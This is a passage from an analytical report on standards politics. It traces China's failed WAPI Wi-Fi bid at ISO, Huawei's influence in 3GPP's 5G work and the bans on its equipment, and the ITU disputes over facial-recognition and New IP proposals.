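China applied to ISO and IEC in July 2004. The United States refused visas to three of the five Chinese delegates to a meeting in Orlando that November. In February 2005 the organisers of a special meeting in Frankfurt took WAPI off the agenda on procedural grounds, and the Chinese delegation walked out. ISO eventually agreed to consider both schemes together, but talks in Beijing that August failed to merge them. National bodies voted on each as an amendment to 8802-11 between 7 October 2005 and 7 March 2006.

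| Proposal | Votes in favour, according to Gao | Share in favour, according to InformationWeek |
|---|---|---|
| WAPI | 8 of 30 (27%) | 22% |
| 802.11i | 24 of 31 (77%) | 86% |

InformationWeek took its figures from ballot documents before ISO announced the result. The counts may differ because ISO tallies participating members separately from all voters. Either way, WAPI fell far short of the two-thirds it needed. By Gao's figures, it needed support from 12 more countries.

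In comments attached to their votes, some members objected to WAPI's relatively closed development, its undisclosed algorithms and its incompatibility with existing Wi-Fi. China published the cipher only in January 2006, three months after the ballot began. The IEEE group had also warned national bodies that the two amendments contradicted each other and could not be combined into one text, and it urged members to approve 802.11i alone. It reported that foreign companies had tried for two years to buy any WAPI device and had failed.

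The group's strongest practical argument was the installed base, which it put at more than 200 million devices capable of using 802.11i, with 275,000 new wireless devices a day. The total looks high, because 200 million devices would take about two years to sell at that rate, and 802.11i was only about 18 months old. It probably included older equipment that owners could upgrade. Even a much smaller installed base would have been far larger than WAPI's, since the version under consideration at ISO had no known commercial deployment.

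China appealed in April and May 2006, accusing IEEE of conspiracy, insults and intimidation. Its standards group claimed to have 49 pieces of evidence, according to InformationWeek's *China Group Claims 'Conspiracy' Behind WLAN Security-Standard Defeat*. At a meeting in Prague that June, the Chinese delegation walked out again.

Some of the complaints had merit. Several ISO members mentioned intense lobbying in their comments, and the IEEE group had circulated *Proposed general comments for NB's on ISO/IEC JTC1 Fast Track ballot* (2006), a set of ready-made objections for national bodies that wanted to vote no. The visa refusals kept Chinese experts out of a meeting where they could have defended their text. But that meeting took place 16 months before the ballot closed, members had five months to study both proposals, and the margin was very wide. A cleaner process probably would not have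 changed the result.

### Trade pressure, the ballot and the installed base

Trade pressure stopped the mandate almost two years before the ballot closed, so the vote did not cause the suspension. But it kept WAPI from becoming an international standard, which China could have used as the basis for a new mandate. China could then have claimed the protection that WTO rules give to regulations based on international standards.

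IEEE members knew the ISO label was valuable but disagreed over whether they wanted it. In IEEE 802's *Motion to approve the attached EC position statement regarding the SC6 review* (2006), an email discussion, Andrew Myles recalled that the label had helped defeat China's WAPI mandate in 2004 and said that defending 802.11 against WAPI had cost millions of dollars. A colleague replied that IEEE had caused the problem itself, because without an ISO version of 802.11, China would have had nothing to amend at ISO and would have had to bring WAPI to IEEE.

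The installed base of Wi-Fi equipment explains more of the outcome than either event does. It let chip makers threaten to leave the Chinese market, because they had customers everywhere else, and it gave national bodies a reason to prefer 802.11i whatever they thought of the cipher. It also divided WAPI's supporters, since companies such as Lenovo were selling laptops with Wi-Fi. Salon (2006) quoted the political scientist Scott Kennedy as saying that China had an "overwhelming record of failure in standards development to date". Gao argues that WAPI failed because the Chinese government left out customers, competing developers and the foreign owners of the existing technology, all of whom it needed to get WAPI adopted.

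Events after 2006 help show whether the secrecy of WAPI's cipher or the installed base of Wi-Fi devices was holding it back. The cipher was now public and China had signalled that foreign companies could have licences, yet WAPI still made no headway. In *The Validity of WAPI IS Option* (2008), the China National Body asked ISO and IEC to adopt WAPI as a stand-alone alternative and disputed IEEE's claim to be the only organisation that could revise the WLAN standards. IEEE 802 answered a renewed proposal in 2009 by pointing to more than a billion devices in use and again inviting China to bring WAPI to IEEE. China withdrew the proposal, and ISO cancelled the project in November 2011.

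None of this amounts to harmful lock-in, because nobody has shown that WAPI was the better scheme. Wi-Fi's early choice of WEP didn't determine what came later either, since IEEE dropped it from the recommended methods in 2004. IEEE's early control lasted in that engineers still decided on Wi-Fi security there, and anyone with a rival idea had to persuade its members or start without an installed base.

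### What China could still require at home

The Chinese government could choose its own equipment without ISO's approval. In December 2005 three ministries told public bodies to give priority to Chinese WLAN technology, which was allowed because China had made no WTO commitments on government procurement. In 2008 China's national body said the country would not adopt 802.11i as a national standard because of its "security loopholes". It also claimed that WAPI use was growing quickly, citing the Beijing Olympics. The evidence for those loopholes was poor. When China cited studies of Wi-Fi attacks in 2009, IEEE 802 replied that the studies concerned networks with no security, WEP or the stopgap method in WPA, and that nobody knew of an attack on the mandatory parts of the current standard.

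The government had a second chance to require WAPI more widely when it regulated phones, because a manufacturer needs official approval before it can sell a model in China. From 2009 the telecoms regulator approved phones with Wi-Fi only if they also supported WAPI. The first iPhone officially sold in China, in October 2009, had no Wi-Fi. Apple added Wi-Fi and WAPI in a version that went on sale there in 2010.

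This rule required much less of manufacturers than the 2003 mandate. They could add WAPI alongside Wi-Fi, so a phone made for the Chinese market still worked with access points elsewhere. Complying required some extra engineering and testing, but manufacturers that refused would have lost access to a very large market. China could therefore get WAPI into phones without persuading any foreign standards committee. But it could not make people use WAPI this way, because a phone connects with whatever security the access point offers, and most access points offered ordinary Wi-Fi.

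## Rivalry and security rules in 5G standardisation at 3GPP

WAPI failed partly because China developed it outside the committee that controlled Wi-Fi. With 5G, Chinese companies worked inside the main standards body, 3GPP. Huawei, a Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, became the most active contributor to 3GPP's 5G work, and by 2021 Chinese organisations held more than a third of the leadership posts in its technical groups. Governments that distrusted Huawei therefore had to deal with a standard it had helped write. Several restricted its equipment anyway, through laws made outside 3GPP.

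### How a proposal becomes part of a release

3GPP publishes its specifications in numbered releases, so manufacturers know which features to build together. *The geopolitics of digital standards* (Teleanu, 2021) describes Release 15 as the first full set of 5G standards. The ITU included Release 15 and Release 16 in its 5G radio specifications in February 2021.

To start new work, one or more 3GPP members submit a description of it with a precise scope. A working group does nothing substantial until the plenary group above it has approved the idea, as *One idea, from proposal to published text* explains. 3GPP's *Third Generation Partnership Project Working Procedures* (2024) requires at least four members to support the proposal. As written, the rule counts memberships, not corporate groups, and Huawei had 12 memberships in 2021.

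Companies then send contributions to each meeting of the working group. The group discusses them, looks for consensus and puts what it accepts into a draft. Once the plenary has approved the specification, every technical change needs a formal change request, which any member may raise, according to *How standards actually get made*. After the plenary later freezes the release, it normally accepts corrections but no new functions, although it can make exceptions by consensus.

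When a group cannot agree and its chair calls a vote on two options, the chair must hold a separate yes/no vote on each and chooses which comes first. Each option needs the usual 71% to pass. If 60% of the voters want option A, 40% want option B and everyone votes only for their own favourite, both fail. A large minority can therefore block a decision, which gives the majority a reason to offer concessions. The largest technical dispute in early 5G ended in such a bargain.

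### The choice of channel codes

Radio links lose and corrupt bits, so a channel code adds extra bits that let the receiver correct errors without a retransmission. 3G and 4G phones used turbo codes for most data, but 5G's higher speeds gave engineers reason to reconsider them. The two main candidates to replace them were low-density parity-check (LDPC) codes, which date from the 1960s, and polar codes, which the Turkish engineer Erdal Arıkan introduced in 2009.

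An LDPC code puts bits into many small, overlapping groups, each of which must contain an even number of ones. If a group arrives as 1, 0, an unreadable bit and 1, the unreadable bit must be 0. Because the groups are small, a chip can check many of them at once and repeat the process until every group has an even number of ones. This makes LDPC codes well suited to sending large amounts of data at high speed.

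Polar codes combine transmissions so that some bit positions become more reliable and others less. Suppose a channel loses half of all bits, and the receiver can detect which ones are missing. The sender has two bits, *u*₁ and *u*₂. It transmits their sum (1 if they differ, 0 if they match) and then *u*₂ by itself. The receiver needs both transmissions to work out *u*₁, so it fails with probability 1 − 0.5² = 75%. Once it has *u*₁, either transmission is enough to recover *u*₂, so it fails only if both are lost, which happens 25% of the time. The average failure rate is still 50%, but the second position is now more reliable than the first. Repeating the step on four bits gives failure rates of about 94%, 56%, 44% and 6%. With enough repetitions, nearly every position becomes almost perfect or almost useless. The sender puts its data in the reliable positions and fills the others with values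 the receiver already has.

Polar codes have strong mathematical guarantees, but a decoder has to work through the bits largely in order, which makes long blocks slow to decode. In 2016 they were also new to industry. According to AccelerComm's *Observations on channel codes for NR eMBB data* (2016), 3GPP's radio group agreed that August to choose the code for 5G's main data channel at its next meeting, in Lisbon in October. Two days before the meeting opened, Huawei (2016) announced a field trial in which polar codes had carried 27 gigabits per second to a receiver, above 5G's target of 20 gigabits per second.

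Qualcomm, Samsung and Nokia favoured LDPC. Huawei's proposal to use polar codes for data listed 28 organisations as supporters. Most were Chinese, but they also included Deutsche Telekom, the Canadian operators Bell and Telus, the American research company InterDigital and several Taiwanese organisations. Another group suggested LDPC for large blocks and polar codes for small ones. Ericsson, Orange, LG, Sony and others signed AccelerComm's *WF on channel codes for NR eMBB data* (2016), which warned of "significant risk" in implementing polar codes because no commercial product used them. It also raised concerns about flexible LDPC decoders. 3GPP's list of documents for the meeting shows that AccelerComm, a British start-up that designs decoders, had proposed combining LDPC with turbo codes.

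The companies supplied most of the technical evidence. A Chinese blog post on Huawei's proposal, *华为主推的Polar Code提案内容*, reproduces some of their claims. Huawei calculated that a polar decoder could process a block of any length within 16 microseconds, and Qualcomm made the same claim for LDPC. Both codes met the target according to their own backers' figures, so those figures could not settle the choice between them.

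In Lisbon the group chose LDPC for large data blocks. In Reno, in November, it extended LDPC to small data blocks and chose polar codes for the control channel, which carries the short messages that tell a phone when and how to transmit. 3GPP's *RAN77 webinar summary* (2017) lists the same division among the essential functions of the first 5G release. *The Politics of 5G Standardization* (2016), by Signals Research Group, an analyst firm that attended the Reno meeting, called the result "an agreement of sorts". The split had some technical merit, since control messages are short, and it gave both camps' patents a place in every 5G phone.

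The decision caused a row in China 18 months later. In May 2018, while the United States was punishing the Chinese equipment maker ZTE for breaching sanctions, internet users accused Lenovo of voting for an American technology and so depriving Huawei of the data channel. Lenovo replied that it had backed LDPC, on which it had done its own research, in Lisbon and polar codes in Reno. Huawei publicly thanked Lenovo for its support, and Lenovo's founder, Liu Chuanzhi, published an open letter defending the company's honour.

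The accusation against Lenovo made little sense under 3GPP's rules. In a formal ballot, polar codes would have needed 71% of the votes. Lenovo and its subsidiary Motorola Mobility could have added only a few, and Ericsson, Nokia, Qualcomm and Samsung would still have been opposed. But the row did show how much national feeling had become attached to a choice with no direct bearing on security, since a channel code protects a message against noise but does not stop an attacker from reading it.

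### Counting influence

3GPP publishes its membership lists, election results and documents, so researchers can count almost everything. Teleanu compiled the member and leader figures from 3GPP's lists, and took the contribution and patent figures from Pohlmann and Blind (2020) and Noble and colleagues (2019).

| Count | Result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Members, October 2021 | China first, with 185 of 764 | Goes by where each subsidiary is registered |
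| Chairs and vice-chairs, October 2021 | China 20, United States 12, South Korea 7 | Measures opportunity, not results |
| 5G contributions, January 2020 | Huawei first, followed by Ericsson, Nokia and Qualcomm | Gives every document the same weight |
| Declared 5G patents, 2020 | Huawei first, followed by Samsung and ZTE | Owners make the declarations themselves |
| Declared 5G patents weighted by likely relevance, 2019 | Ericsson first, Huawei fifth | Depends on how assessors judge relevance |

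Even the membership count is uncertain. By these numbers China had 24% of the members, but a chart in the same report gives 19.2%. Registration by country also obscures which members belong to the same company. Ericsson alone had 11 memberships through its national branches.

The trend in leadership is clearer. China's share of chairs and vice-chairs rose from 17% in 2012 to 19% in 2017 and 36% in 2021, while the American share rose from 13% to 25% and then fell to 21%. Among companies, Samsung held seven posts and Huawei six. Most of China's increase came after Release 15 was well under way, too late to explain the basic design of 5G. 3GPP's rules also limit what a nation can gain from these posts. Chairs must act impartially and serve two-year terms, normally no more than two in a row. A working group has at most three elected leaders, and no more than two can belong to companies that count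 towards the same regional partner, unless nobody else stands.

Contribution counts are the most publicised figures but the least reliable. By January 2020, Ericsson, Nokia and Qualcomm had each submitted more than 10,000 5G contributions and had more than 2,000 approved, and Huawei had even more. But a contribution can be anything from a new design to a small correction. *How a 3GPP document is made* counts 1,629,581 3GPP documents of all kinds. The Lisbon list also includes routine letters between working groups, and three consecutive documents from Huawei and its chip subsidiary HiSilicon on the narrow topic of switching a reference signal. The same ideas combined in one document would count as one contribution instead of three.

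Counting only approved contributions measures a company's influence slightly better, but groups approve uncontroversial corrections most easily, and a company that persuades others to drop a bad idea gets no credit. Huawei led the count but failed to get polar codes adopted for the data channel. A better measure would follow individual disputes and record what each company first asked for and what it got. That takes far more work than counting, which may be why such evidence is rare.

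Patent declarations have a different flaw, which is that no authority routinely checks them. A company declares a patent essential if it believes that nobody can build to the standard without using it. Companies have reason to declare generously, because a large portfolio helps in royalty negotiations. When Noble and colleagues weighted the declarations by how likely each patent was to be essential, Huawei dropped from first to fifth.

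Teleanu also cites researchers who warn against overestimating China's impact, and describes Huawei's work at 3GPP more as a strategy to sell its technology than as part of a political plan. Commercial and political aims can overlap, since the Chinese government treats 5G as a strategic industry. Judging by the published numbers, Huawei was one of about five companies without which 3GPP could hardly have finished 5G, but none of them could decide matters alone.

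### Protections that operators can leave off

The important decisions for users' security were in a separate specification, TS 33.501, which sets out how 5G phones and networks protect their traffic. It distinguishes between what equipment must support and what an operator must switch on, so equipment may have to support a protection that the operator can leave off.

One example is how 5G hides the subscriber's identity. Every SIM has a permanent identity number, and in earlier generations a phone would send it unencrypted whenever a network requested it. Police forces and criminals could use fake base stations to collect these numbers and find out who was nearby. In 5G, the home operator can put a public key on the SIM, which the phone uses to encrypt the part of the number that identifies the subscriber. The encryption uses new random data each time, so an eavesdropper sees a different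 string at every attempt. Only the home operator can decrypt it.

Phones have had to support encryption of the subscriber's permanent identifier since Release 15, but the home operator decides whether to use it. If the operator has not put a key on the SIM, the phone applies the "null scheme", which sends the identifier in the new 5G format without encrypting it or warning the subscriber.

3GPP's timetable further delayed the benefit of concealed identities. 3GPP aimed to finish the parts needed for non-standalone 5G by December 2017 and prioritised the standalone version only afterwards, until June 2018. A non-standalone network uses 5G radio but relies on a 4G core, which does not support concealed identities. Many early 5G customers therefore had faster connections with 4G's identity protection. An attacker who can push a phone down to 2G also avoids the newer protections.

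Integrity protection for user data followed a similar course. It adds to each packet a short code that only the phone and the network can compute, and the receiver discards any packet whose code does not match. Encryption alone hides a message but does not always prevent someone from changing it. With the kind of cipher used in mobile networks, flipping a bit in the encrypted text flips the same bit in the decrypted message, so an attacker who can guess a packet's contents can alter them without knowing the key. In 2018 researchers in Bochum and Abu Dhabi used this weakness in 4G to redirect a phone to a fake website.

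Release 15 required phones and base stations to support integrity protection for user data, but phones needed to manage it only up to 64 kilobits per second, about the speed of a dial-up modem. The limit was probably this low because checking every packet at 5G speeds takes processing power. Release 16 required support at a phone's full data rate, and Release 17 extended integrity protection to data on 4G connections. Using it remained optional in all three releases. 5G equipment must also support encryption of user data, but operators may turn even that off, partly because some countries restrict encryption.

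3GPP's members thus raised the minimum within one release, without replacing 5G. Phones built to Release 15 may keep their old limit, so some compatibility lock-in remains, but it is mild compared with that of 2G, whose ciphers survived for decades. The harder problem is that nobody outside an operator can easily tell which protections it has turned on. Huawei says it submitted 385 contributions on 5G security in 2019 and 253 in 2020, more than any other company. These totals cannot show whether its proposals strengthened or weakened security, and operators, not Huawei, decide whether to leave a protection off.

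### Rules that governments made elsewhere

A 3GPP specification describes how equipment must behave. It cannot guarantee that a manufacturer writes its software carefully, or that the manufacturer's home government will never order it to help with spying or sabotage. 3GPP has written security tests for network equipment, but a product could pass them all and later receive a malicious update. Governments that worried about Huawei mostly had this kind of risk in mind, so a better 3GPP standard would not have satisfied them.

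Australia in effect barred Huawei and ZTE from its 5G networks in August 2018. In May 2019 the United States put Huawei on a list of companies that need a licence to receive American technology. Since 2021 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has published a "Covered List" of equipment it considers a security risk, and since late 2022 it has refused to authorise new Huawei and ZTE models for sale. Congress has provided almost $5 billion to reimburse small operators for replacing the Huawei and ZTE equipment they had already installed.

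In January 2020 Britain chose a compromise, keeping Huawei out of the core of its 5G networks and limiting it to 35% of the rest. It reversed that decision in July, after new American export rules cut Huawei off from many of the chips it needed and British security officials concluded that they could no longer vouch for its products. Operators had to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment by the end of 2020 and must remove it by the end of 2027. The Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 then gave ministers the legal power to enforce this. BIIA's *The next link in supply chain regulation* compares that Act and the FCC's list with the EU's latest plans.

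The EU began with non-binding advice. Its 5G toolbox, which member states agreed in January 2020, recommended that they assess the risk posed by each supplier and keep high-risk ones out of sensitive parts of the network. It also recommended checking that operators had implemented the security measures in existing 5G standards, which is one way for a government to turn an optional feature into an expected one. In June 2023 the European Commission urged governments to reduce their dependence on high-risk suppliers, including Huawei.

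Some member states passed their own laws. According to *Procesul Huawei împotriva statului român a fost suspendat* (Moise, 2026), a 2021 Romanian law allows operators to use 5G equipment only from manufacturers that the government has authorised, and the government refused to authorise Huawei in February 2024. Four Huawei companies sued. In July 2026 the Bucharest Court of Appeal suspended the case until the EU's Court of Justice rules on a similar Estonian law.

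The Estonian case could limit the security measures governments can impose. *EU Court To Clarify EU Boundaries On National Security Measures* (Myers, 2026) reports that in March 2026 an Advocate General advised the court, in a non-binding opinion, that a state must show a "genuine, present, and sufficiently serious" risk and assess the particular equipment. General suspicion of the manufacturer's country would not be enough, and operators that bear a disproportionate burden may deserve compensation. In June 2026 a Copenhagen court ordered the Danish state to pay the operator TDC NET US$12 million for removing equipment it had bought from Huawei since 2011, according to *Danish court orders state to pay telecoms firm US$12m* (Xu, 2026).

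### The EU's 2026 proposal

On 20 January 2026 the European Commission proposed a revised Cybersecurity Act that would replace advice with law. According to Cullen International's *Revised Cybersecurity Act CSA2* (2026), it would require operators to phase out high-risk suppliers' components from the key parts of 5G networks listed in an annex. CMS's *The CSA2 digital sovereignty or protectionism* explains that mobile operators would have at most 36 months from the publication of a list of suppliers to do so. The proposal covers 18 critical sectors, according to the European Parliament's *Cybersecurity Act 2* (2026).

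The Commission also wanted to designate whole countries as cybersecurity risks. The grounds included laws that make companies report software flaws to the state early, a lack of independent courts, and credible signs of cyberattacks from the country's territory. Companies that such a country controls would count as high-risk suppliers. According to Inside Privacy's *European Commission proposes Cybersecurity Act 2*, they would lose access to public contracts, EU funding and certification, as well as their place in European standardisation work.

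This last exclusion would have extended the rule from equipment to who may write standards. ETSI, which has more than 900 member organisations in 64 countries, objected in a formal paper, according to Help Net Security's *EU cybersecurity standards are at risk if supplier ban passes*. The clause applied to work that the Commission had requested, and companies can join 3GPP through its Chinese partner as well as through ETSI, so the clause might not have kept Huawei out of 3GPP.

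Member states resisted other parts. In May, several asked whether the EU had the power to act at all, since national security is a matter for each state, according to Mondaq's *EU Cybersecurity Act 2 Advances Amid Member States’ Concerns Over EU Competence* (2026). By September, they wanted the 36-month deadline to depend on the level of risk, the state of the network and the available alternatives, according to a draft reported by Reuters and summarised in Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers*.

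Around the start of December, EU governments dropped the plan to designate countries. *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China* (Kitson, 2026) cites a Politico report that governments feared economic retaliation from Beijing. Regulators would instead judge individual companies and keep the power to ban or remove dangerous equipment. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, criticised the retreat and argued that the EU could lose geopolitical influence if it would not name its adversaries. The act still has to complete the legislative procedure (*Страны ЕС отказались от идеи объявлять целые государства киберугрозой*, 2026). If its standards clause stays tied to designated countries, the clause will exclude nobody.

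### What Huawei's position in 3GPP did and did not protect

Huawei's standing in 3GPP did not protect it from these restrictions. Its contributions gave it no legal right to sell equipment, and governments did not need 3GPP's permission to impose bans. The common standard may have made bans easier, because Ericsson, Nokia and Samsung build to the same specifications, so an operator can replace Huawei's equipment without its customers needing new phones.

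Replacement was still expensive. Operators had already installed Huawei's equipment, and one supplier's parts often do not work with another's within a radio site because 3GPP left some of the connections between them unspecified. In 2018 five large operators founded the O-RAN Alliance to open those connections and reduce their dependence on the main suppliers. European governments' caution in 2026 also had causes outside the standard: the cost of removing installed equipment, doubts about the EU's legal powers and fear of Chinese retaliation.

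Huawei's position in 3GPP did keep its technology in 5G. A 5G network with no Huawei equipment still uses polar codes on its control channel, and Huawei can claim royalties on its essential patents from the manufacturers. Teleanu makes the same point about Open RAN, which builds on 3GPP's specifications and so includes technology that Huawei contributed to heavily.

The United States also had to accommodate Huawei in standards work. After the 2019 listing, American companies were unsure whether discussing a design with Huawei's engineers in a meeting counted as an illegal export, and some limited their participation. This risked giving Huawei more influence over the standards, even though the rules were meant to weaken the company. In June 2020 the Commerce Department allowed American companies to share certain technology with Huawei to develop standards. Of all the measures, this exemption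 is the clearest case of Huawei's role in standards bodies changing what a government required, but it concerned participation in meetings rather than the safety of networks.

### 6G

The contest has now moved to 6G. 3GPP held a 6G workshop in Incheon, South Korea, in March 2025 and began technical studies in Release 20 later that year. It plans to continue the studies into 2027 and to include the first 6G specifications in Release 21. Manufacturers expect those specifications towards the end of the decade. Chinese, European, American, Korean and Japanese companies are all taking part, so the supplier bans have not split the standard into rival versions.

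3GPP's members can revisit their 5G choices in 6G. Anyone proposing a new channel code will have to show that it beats LDPC and polar codes by enough to justify new chip designs, but 5G's designers dropped turbo codes despite a much larger installed base. Many companies also want 6G to launch as a standalone system, rather than on the previous generation's core as 5G did. 5G also left open whether operators will have to switch on the security protections that phones already support. Members can still decide this before any 6G equipment is in use, when a stricter rule would cost the least to adopt.

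## Facial recognition, New IP and AI at the ITU

Governments that distrusted Huawei had no special vote at 3GPP, but at the ITU a single government can stop a standard if it acts in time. In 2019 Chinese companies proposed ITU standards for facial recognition in surveillance cameras, and a group that included Huawei asked the ITU to start designing a new internet protocol. Neither proposal became a standard. The ITU has since taken on a lot of AI work, and its member states made AI standards a priority at a conference in Doha in November 2026.

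### How a proposal becomes a Recommendation

The ITU's standardisation sector, ITU-T, divides its work among study groups. Each group has a list of broad topics, called Questions, such as video systems or network security. The sector's assembly reviews these lists every four years. A government or company that wants a new standard submits a contribution under a suitable Question. If the group accepts the idea, it opens a work item and appoints an editor, and specialists revise the draft over several meetings. When the group considers the text ready, it puts the text through one of the ITU's two approval procedures.

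| | Alternative approval process (AAP) | Traditional approval process (TAP) |
|---|---|---|
| Meant for | Ordinary technical texts | Texts with policy or regulatory implications |
| Who reviews the draft | Governments and companies, for four weeks | Governments, with at least three months' notice |
| What it needs to pass | No substantive comments, or a further decision once the group has dealt with them | 70% of replies in favour, then a study group meeting at which no government opposes it |

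The last condition gives a single government far more power than the 70% test suggests. Suppose 40 governments reply and 30 say yes. With 75% in favour, the study group may consider the text, but if one of the other ten comes to the meeting and formally opposes it, the text fails. At 3GPP, 75% of the votes would have been enough to approve the text, and most of the voters would have been companies.

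Governments also elect the head of the standardisation bureau and decide what the ITU may work on. Companies that are sector members do much of the drafting, but under the traditional process they have no say in the final decision. This gives a company that wants quick approval a reason to present its proposal as purely technical, and gives governments that oppose the proposal a reason to call it policy.

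### The facial-recognition draft

In December 2019 the *Financial Times* reported that the Chinese companies ZTE, China Telecom and Dahua (a security camera maker) were among those proposing ITU standards for facial recognition and other surveillance. Teleanu followed one of the drafts, which China Telecom had submitted that year to Study Group 16, the ITU's multimedia group. The draft set out requirements for facial recognition in video surveillance by public bodies and private firms.

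The draft described how police could search for suspects, hotels and airports could check identities, and shops could recognise customers. One example was tracking a person who often appeared at certain places in a shopping mall. A system had to find faces in pictures and video, extract their features and store them in a searchable database. It also had to accept images from sources including mobile phones and scanned photographs.

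China Telecom specified three kinds of facial matching. A one-to-one match compares two images to confirm a claimed identity, as when a border officer checks a traveller against a passport. A one-to-many match looks for one face in a library. The third kind compares every face in one library with every face in another, and can identify a crowd of people who never claimed an identity. Comparing 1,000 faces from a street camera with a register of a million people would take a billion comparisons.

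Critics, mostly from European countries, objected that the draft covered systems that could detect race, skin colour, gender and age, which could lead to discrimination or false accusations against members of particular groups. The text also did not make clear that operators may not sell facial data or share it without consent. Others argued that a technical committee should not set the conditions for facial recognition, because legislators were still debating them.

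These objections have different remedies. China Telecom could have answered the complaint about data sales by adding a paragraph, but no amendment would satisfy critics who think a parliament should decide the whole subject. Other critics did not oppose technical standards for facial recognition but thought ISO and IEC were better places to develop them. They also suspected that China Telecom had chosen a multimedia group to avoid attention.

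The draft began on the faster approval track. Several governments protested that it had policy implications, and in June 2020 the ITU confirmed that the draft would go through the traditional process instead. After several more rounds of argument, the working party dropped it in April 2021. The change of procedure probably contributed, since any one government could now block the text at the final meeting.

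China Telecom's requirements for facial recognition never became an ITU standard, but the ITU had already approved general requirements for intelligent video surveillance in 2015. ISO and IEC had also published a standard in 2019 on using biometrics in video surveillance, which referred directly to facial recognition. Facial recognition systems were already on sale, and rejecting China Telecom's text did not protect anyone from them.

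### Do developing countries turn ITU standards into policy?

Much of the alarm about the drafts came from a claim in the same *Financial Times* report that developing countries in Africa, the Middle East and Asia commonly adopt ITU standards as policy. If so, a Chinese company could draft an ITU standard that then became a rule in dozens of countries that never debated it.

Some adoptions are easy to document. India's 2000 rules on digital signatures require certificates to follow version 3 of X.509, an ITU Recommendation on the format of digital certificates. National telephone numbers around the world follow another Recommendation, E.164, which limits international numbers to 15 digits. These examples show that ITU texts can become binding in developing countries, but both standards had the advantage of compatibility. X.509 was already widely used on the web when India chose it, and a country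 that ignored E.164 would have trouble receiving calls from abroad.

A facial-recognition standard has much less of this advantage, because a camera network in Nairobi does not have to work with one in Dakar. It would have to spread in another way, such as a ministry copying the ITU's requirements into a tender. A supplier that had helped write those requirements would then have products ready to meet them. Such copying is plausible, especially where a ministry has few specialists of its own. WTO rules also give governments a reason to use international standards when they regulate.

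The ITU also teaches governments about its standards. ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026) describes a Japanese-funded project that trained 253 people from 16 member states in AI technology and standards during 2025. Training officials does not show that their governments adopt the standards, and China Telecom's draft cannot show whether they do, because there was never an approved text to adopt. Supporting the claim about surveillance would require laws or contracts that name an ITU surveillance Recommendation, along with evidence that the buyer would otherwise have asked for something different. X.509 and telephone numbers are weak evidence for that claim.

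### What Huawei wanted from New IP

The Internet Protocol (IP) labels each packet of data with the addresses of its sender and its destination. Machines called routers forward each packet on a best-effort basis, with no guarantee of when it will arrive. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) develops the protocol, and anyone can take part in the IETF's work without paying a fee or becoming a member.

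In September 2019 Huawei, China Mobile, China Unicom and China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology submitted a paper called *New IP, Shaping Future Network* to ITU-T's advisory group, which reviews the sector's priorities. According to Teleanu, they argued that the existing network had problems with performance, structure and security. They wanted ITU-T to study these problems and plan for the next decade, including a new protocol system. They did not submit a draft standard, and the fullest account of the design came from Huawei's presentations and website.

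One element of New IP was variable-length addresses. IPv6, the current version of the Internet Protocol, uses 16-byte addresses. A sensor that sends a 10-byte temperature reading must add a 40-byte header, of which 32 bytes are addresses, so addresses make up 64% of the packet. If each address took two bytes and the rest of the header stayed the same, the packet would shrink from 50 bytes to 22, which would matter for a battery-powered sensor. However, the IETF had already developed ways to compress IPv6 headers on low-power networks without replacing the protocol.

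Huawei also wanted packets to carry "contracts" that the equipment along the route would enforce. For instance, a message to a factory robot could specify a maximum delay, which today's internet does not guarantee. A third idea, ManyNets, would replace the single internet with many different networks joined by gateways.

Huawei proposed a shut-off protocol to defend against denial-of-service attacks, in which thousands of machines flood a target with traffic until it stops working. The protocol would let the victim's network send a blocking request to the networks where the traffic started, which is more efficient than filtering the flood when it arrives.

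### The replies to New IP

Internet engineers answered that Huawei had not shown why the existing protocol could not do these things. Hascall Sharp and Olaf Kolkman, writing for the Internet Society, a non-profit that supports open internet standards, pointed out that the internet's original purpose was to connect different kinds of network. The IETF, IEEE, 3GPP and ITU-T's own study groups were already working on several of the problems. Some of the proposed techniques were years old, and network operators had chosen not to use them for business reasons that renaming the techniques would not change.

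Compatibility was a more serious difficulty, because the new design could not work directly with existing IP equipment. Operators would have to replace that equipment or run two systems with gateways between them, and either would be expensive. Austria and other governments warned in 2020 that the cost would especially burden developing countries, and that even discussing a new architecture could unsettle companies planning to invest in the current one. They wanted ITU-T to keep to telecommunications and not redesign the internet.

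The political objection was about control. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet domain names, warned that routers and other equipment along the route could identify exactly which user was doing what. The September 2019 paper had also proposed that ITU-T take responsibility for a "top-down design", and some engineers feared that government control of the protocol would follow. Huawei replied that New IP had nothing to do with internet governance, that the shut-off protocol was only a defence against attacks, and that American researchers had proposed similar ideas.

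Teleanu treats the claim that New IP was meant for surveillance as an assumption. Internet service providers can already identify their customers and cut them off, so governments did not need a new protocol to do this. New IP might still have made it simpler and more automatic, which would matter to dissidents.

### How New IP stopped, and what came back

New IP failed at the ITU without a formal vote. After the first paper met resistance, Huawei and others asked Study Groups 11 and 13 to adopt four new Questions for the next four-year period. The proposals used a new name, Future Vertical Communication Networks, but still included ManyNets and guaranteed delivery times. Adopting a Question would have put the subject on the ITU's agenda for years before anyone had agreed on a design. The groups could not agree to approve the Questions or even to keep discussing them.

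Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, calls this a rejection. It credits the UK, Norway and several EU states with coordinated action against Chinese proposals at the ITU, and says Chinese delegates kept introducing parts of the design in smaller proposals there and elsewhere. Teleanu gives examples. In March 2020 Futurewei, Huawei's American research company, submitted a draft to the IETF on the limits of current packet forwarding, and had revised it three times by June 2021. In March 2021 ITU-T's Study Group 13 received proposals for a "polymorphic network" that might support 6G.

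Splitting up a rejected plan can help get it past people who would oppose the whole. But IETF engineers had also asked for smaller proposals, which let them judge each part separately. Participants Teleanu interviewed said the IETF prefers to take up parts of a proposal and might have considered some of Huawei's, but lost interest because Huawei would only discuss the complete architecture.

Like New IP's sponsors, ETSI's group on "Non-IP Networking" argued that existing protocols did not suit new applications, and its approach was also incompatible with them. The ETSI work attracted far less attention, although anyone mainly worried about a divided internet should have worried about both. This difference suggests that New IP's sponsors mattered as much as its content.

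### Norms, markets and China's influence

Chatham House sees New IP as part of a wider Chinese effort to turn national standards into international ones through state-dominated campaigns. Writing before the ITU's leadership election of September 2022, it said that standards bodies could become a way of spreading "digital authoritarianism". By contrast, Matt Sheehan and Jacob Feldgoise argued in *What Washington Gets Wrong About China and Technical Standards* (2023) that American policymakers misread China's role in standards.

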